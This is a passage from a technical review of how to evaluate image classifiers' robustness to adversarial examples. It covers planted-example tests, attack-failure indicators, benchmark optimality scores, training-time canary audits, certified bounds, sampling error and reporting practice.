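1. The tester makes many random variations of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
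2. The tester runs both groups through the network's remaining layers, which stay as they were.
3. A new last layer learns to put the original image and the inner variations in one class and the variations at the limit in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, the tester skips the image.
4. The tester runs the attack from the original evaluation on this two-class model. Every variation at the limit is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
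5. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to see how easy the task was.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. If a defence also has a detector, the attack must pass two versions of the test. In one it must find planted examples that escape the detector, and in the other it must find examples that trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should fail the other.

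Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations had overstated their robustness, and it flagged 11. Two of the 13 had not been broken before. For one of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04 on the test because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the error and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

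The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its predicted label instead of the true label, so on some images it corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the two-class model makes no mistakes on unchanged images. In the other, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

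The method's weak point is that testers can adjust its difficulty, for example by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. This gives testers a lot of freedom to choose a version they will pass, so they should always report the success rate of random changes beside the score. The test can also be too strict, since four of the improved attacks that broke these defences still scored below 0.95. A low score undermines a claim that a model is robust, but it doesn't invalidate adversarial examples that an attack has already found.

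The test works with any kind of attack, so a tester could use it to check that a black-box attack such as Square Attack or HopSkipJump finds planted examples before citing the attack's failure as evidence against gradient masking. The malware defence described earlier lacked such a check. The standard version of the test needs a network with a linear last layer, and other designs need their own version.

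### Reading the attack's record

A gradient attack also produces losses, gradients and intermediate images, which Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) use in *Indicators of Attack Failure* to detect six faults automatically.

| Fault | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the derivative of the faulty part |
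| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still brought 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
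| Failed transfer | The image fools the simplified model used in the search but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third fault affected PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries, so many researchers may have thrown away successful attacks without knowing it.

At least one indicator flagged the original evaluation of each of seven defences. Applying the remedies cut robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The indicators gave no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. The 9% was for k-Winners Take All, where two warnings remained after the remedies. That evaluation probably still overstated robustness, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the same type of defence to 0.16%.

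Pintor and colleagues then ran two versions of APGD on six newer defences, most of them from RobustBench. The last warning appeared for all six, on two to ten of the ten images checked, and they call all these evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck with no limit on the perturbation is suspicious, but this doesn't show that it missed any adversarial examples within 8/255.

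They also argue that their indicators find the same problems as RobustBench's black-box warning with much less computation. This is plausible for faults that visibly disturb the search, but a search can also converge smoothly to the wrong place. They accept that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators is triggered. A successful black-box attack also produces an adversarial example that anyone can check, whereas an indicator gives only a reason for suspicion.

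### Comparing attacks with the best known result

Testers also need to know which attack to use, and which implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. Together these changes give the best known curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget.

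An attack's optimality measures how close its own curve comes to that one:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*),

where ρ is accuracy on unchanged images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best known curve up to ε₀. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20 brightness steps, so that ρ · ε₀ is 18. If the best known curve has an area of 6 and the attack's curve an area of 7.2, the optimality is 10.8/12, or 90%.

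No attack averaged 100% across the models. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted version of APGD ranked first, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. The choice of implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, highlights APGD under the ℓ1 norm, which scored 90.9% in one implementation and 26% in another. The second used five random starts by default instead of one and used its budget on them. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% in the original code, which used cross-entropy.

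All the attacks in the comparison use gradients, and Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free ones to future work. An optimality of 100% therefore means only that no other gradient attack in the collection did better. If a model's gradients are masked, every attack may fail, and the best known curve would then also be too high.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to build new sets of attacks and compare them with AutoAttack on 30 robust models. Under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack's optimality was at least 98% on every model, which suggests that the alarm about RobustBench models was exaggerated. On 13 held-out models, the largest new set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 under ℓ∞ and on 12 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ differences were all below one percentage point. But the new sets contain no black-box attack, so replacing AutoAttack with one of them would remove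 the check that Square Attack provides.

### Looking for weak cases

All these methods try to improve an average over ordinary test images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, instead describes a search for a model's weakest cases. The auditor picks training images that seem close to a decision boundary, gives each the most plausible wrong label according to a reference model, and trains the defended model on data that includes these "canaries". For each canary whose false label the model has learned, the auditor runs 20 steps of PGD to find a small change that restores the true label.

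The auditors planted 500 canaries in the CIFAR-10 training set, 1% of the total, and trained a network on it using Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The network learned 337 of the false labels, and PGD reversed 307 of these (91.10%) at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified test images. For a network trained with TRADES, the ordinary attack had a similar success rate, 38.65%, but only 64.29% of the learned canaries were reversed. The audit can therefore distinguish defences that look alike in a standard test.

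The gap between 91% and 37% is harder to interpret. A reverted canary is an image that the model now classifies correctly, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense and doesn't lower the bound on robust accuracy. The model has also seen thousands of correctly labelled images of the same class, which probably makes a false label easy to undo. When the auditors chose images at random and gave them the most plausible wrong label, the network learned only 67 canaries, but 85.07% of those reverted. Careful selection seems mainly to have increased the number of usable canaries, rather than to have found weaker ones.

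The audit requires retraining the model on altered data, so nobody can run it on a finished model from outside. It is a promising way to compare training methods. Black-box attacks could replace PGD in the audit, but the auditors haven't tried that yet.

### Upper and lower bounds

However good the attacks, their result remains an upper bound. A proof gives a bound from the other side, so for the same model, images and threat model

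certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The small digit network of Tjeng and colleagues is a rare case where the exact robust accuracy is known (51.02%), along with a lower bound (37.51%) and an upper bound (60.78%). Without the exact solver, a careful tester could have said only that robust accuracy lay between those two bounds.

For large classifiers, the lower bound is often missing or not very useful. Carlini and colleagues note that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and these networks tend to be less accurate. In the canary study, a ResNet-18 trained for certification classified 35.94% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.22% for one that had ordinary adversarial training.

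Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. The certificate belongs to the voting classifier and not to the network inside it, so a tester can't combine it with an attack on the network alone. It also has a small chance of being wrong, usually 0.1% per image, because p comes from a sample of noisy copies.

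A certificate is valid against both white-box and black-box attackers because it covers every change within the radius, but it applies only to the images someone has certified. In the canary study, the average certified radius under smoothing was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The auditors found no successful attack inside any certified radius, so the guarantees held, but for some images they covered only very small changes.

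### Sampling error

Both bounds also depend on which images the tester happened to use. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives the margin for a robust accuracy of 59%, which is close to that of the top ImageNet models on RobustBench when Djilani and colleagues tested them.

| Images | Margin, percentage points |
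|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 |
| 500 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 |

Samples of 500 images are common. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) follows what it calls standard practice by certifying every twentieth image of the CIFAR-10 test set. The margin of error doesn't measure the strength of the attack, so a weak attack run on a million images gives a very precise estimate of robustness that is still too high.

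Comparisons between two models can be more precise than these margins suggest if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that, of 5,000 images, 70 survive the attack only on model A and 30 only on model B. Model A leads by 0.8 points, and the margin of that difference is about ±0.4 because the images on which the models agree cancel out. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), for example, accuracy on unchanged images was about two points lower on a sample of 200 than on the full test set, but the improvement from better training settings was about three points on every sample size.

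Small samples are especially bad at ruling out rare failures. If an attack breaks no extra images among 1,000, as in Melis and colleagues' tests of Square Attack on adversarially trained models, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is above the 0.2-point threshold for RobustBench's warning. But even one extra broken image is a valid correction to the score on that set, because the attack has shown for certain that the image can be broken.

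Claims about a training method, as opposed to one trained model, are also subject to error from random variation between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks trained identically except for their random starting values can differ greatly in certified robustness. The standard deviation between them was larger than nearly all the improvements recorded in 11 papers, none of which gave any measure of uncertainty. Accuracy under attack may vary less, but researchers can't tell if they train only one network per method.

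### What to report

The main figure should be the worst case for each image over all attacks:

robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ s(a, i),

where s(a, i) is 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Results for each level of access should stand beside it, because they answer a different question, namely how much a particular kind of attacker could achieve. The following report is for an imaginary model tested on 5,000 images.

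| Attacks | Target queries per image | Accuracy under these attacks alone | New images broken | Bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.0% | – | 80.0% |
| White-box | – | 60.0% | 1,000 | 60.00% |
| Score-based | 5,000 | 71.0% | 6 | 59.88% |
| Label-only | 10,000 | 76.0% | 2 | 59.84% |
| Transfer, robust surrogates | 1 | 72.0% | 22 | 59.40% |

The black-box attacks broke 30 images that the white-box attacks had missed, but a reader who saw only the third column would think they added nothing. The 22 images broken by transfer attacks deserve a closer look, since the misses could be due to a fault in the white-box search. Djilani and colleagues' study of leading ImageNet models has no column for images that only the black-box attacks broke.

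For attacks that use queries, the report should include the curve of attack success against number of queries that Dong and colleagues recommend, and it should count failed attacks. They also recommend a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. This takes little compute with attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, because one run gives the whole curve.

The report should also give the threat model, every attack setting, the number of images and how the tester chose them, and a certified lower bound if there is one. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a huge table of similar ones. They also say that later papers should cite the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a defence, so if a defence claimed 99% and someone reduced it to 80%, those papers should compare with 80%.

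### Wider tests and comparable scores

A fixed benchmark has an advantage over this kind of report because everyone runs the same attacks with the same settings. If researchers choose their own, a model may rank higher only because its designers were worse at attacking it. This is one reason AutoAttack has lasted. Habibi and colleagues still described it as the standard tool in September 2026.

A fixed test can become outdated as new attacks appear. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, ranks the belief that withstanding a fixed set of attacks indicates safety as the most consequential untested assumption in the field. It argues that new attacks routinely break models that had withstood a seemingly sufficient set, so every leaderboard position is provisional. For the best adversarially trained models, however, the changes have been small. On the 2021 leaderboard,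 an additional white-box attack lowered the scores of the three highest entries shown by Croce and colleagues by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. The risk is much greater for new kinds of defence.

The perturbation budget is another fixed choice that affects rankings. Scionis and colleagues found that under ℓ∞ attack, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking when the budget changed. Only one pair of models changed order beyond the usual budget under that norm, so most of the movement presumably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unchanged images affects the ranking more. They propose a single score for the whole robustness curve, measured against the best model on each image. This score removes the need to choose an arbitrary budget, but it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

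A reasonable compromise is to keep the fixed score for ranking and report the lowest known accuracy beside it, as RobustBench already does. The fixed test can also be offered in several sizes. Scionis and colleagues offer sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each containing the smaller ones, so a tester with little computing power can stop early and someone else can continue the same run. A similar series that included score-based, label-only and transfer attacks would be better suited to testing against black-box attacks.

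The extra computation is manageable if the aim is only to tighten the bound. For the imaginary model above, the score-based attack needs to run only on the 3,000 images on which the white-box attacks failed, which takes at most 15 million queries. At 100 queries a second, that is about 42 hours, and much less if a graphics processor handles many images at once. Reporting each level of access separately requires running the attack on all 4,000 correctly classified images, which takes up to a third more queries.

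Skilled labour is scarcer than computing time in robustness testing. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. When Athalye and colleagues tested the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Publishing the code and the trained model removes most of the rebuilding work. Publishing the list of images that survived the attacks also helps, because the next tester can go straight to them.
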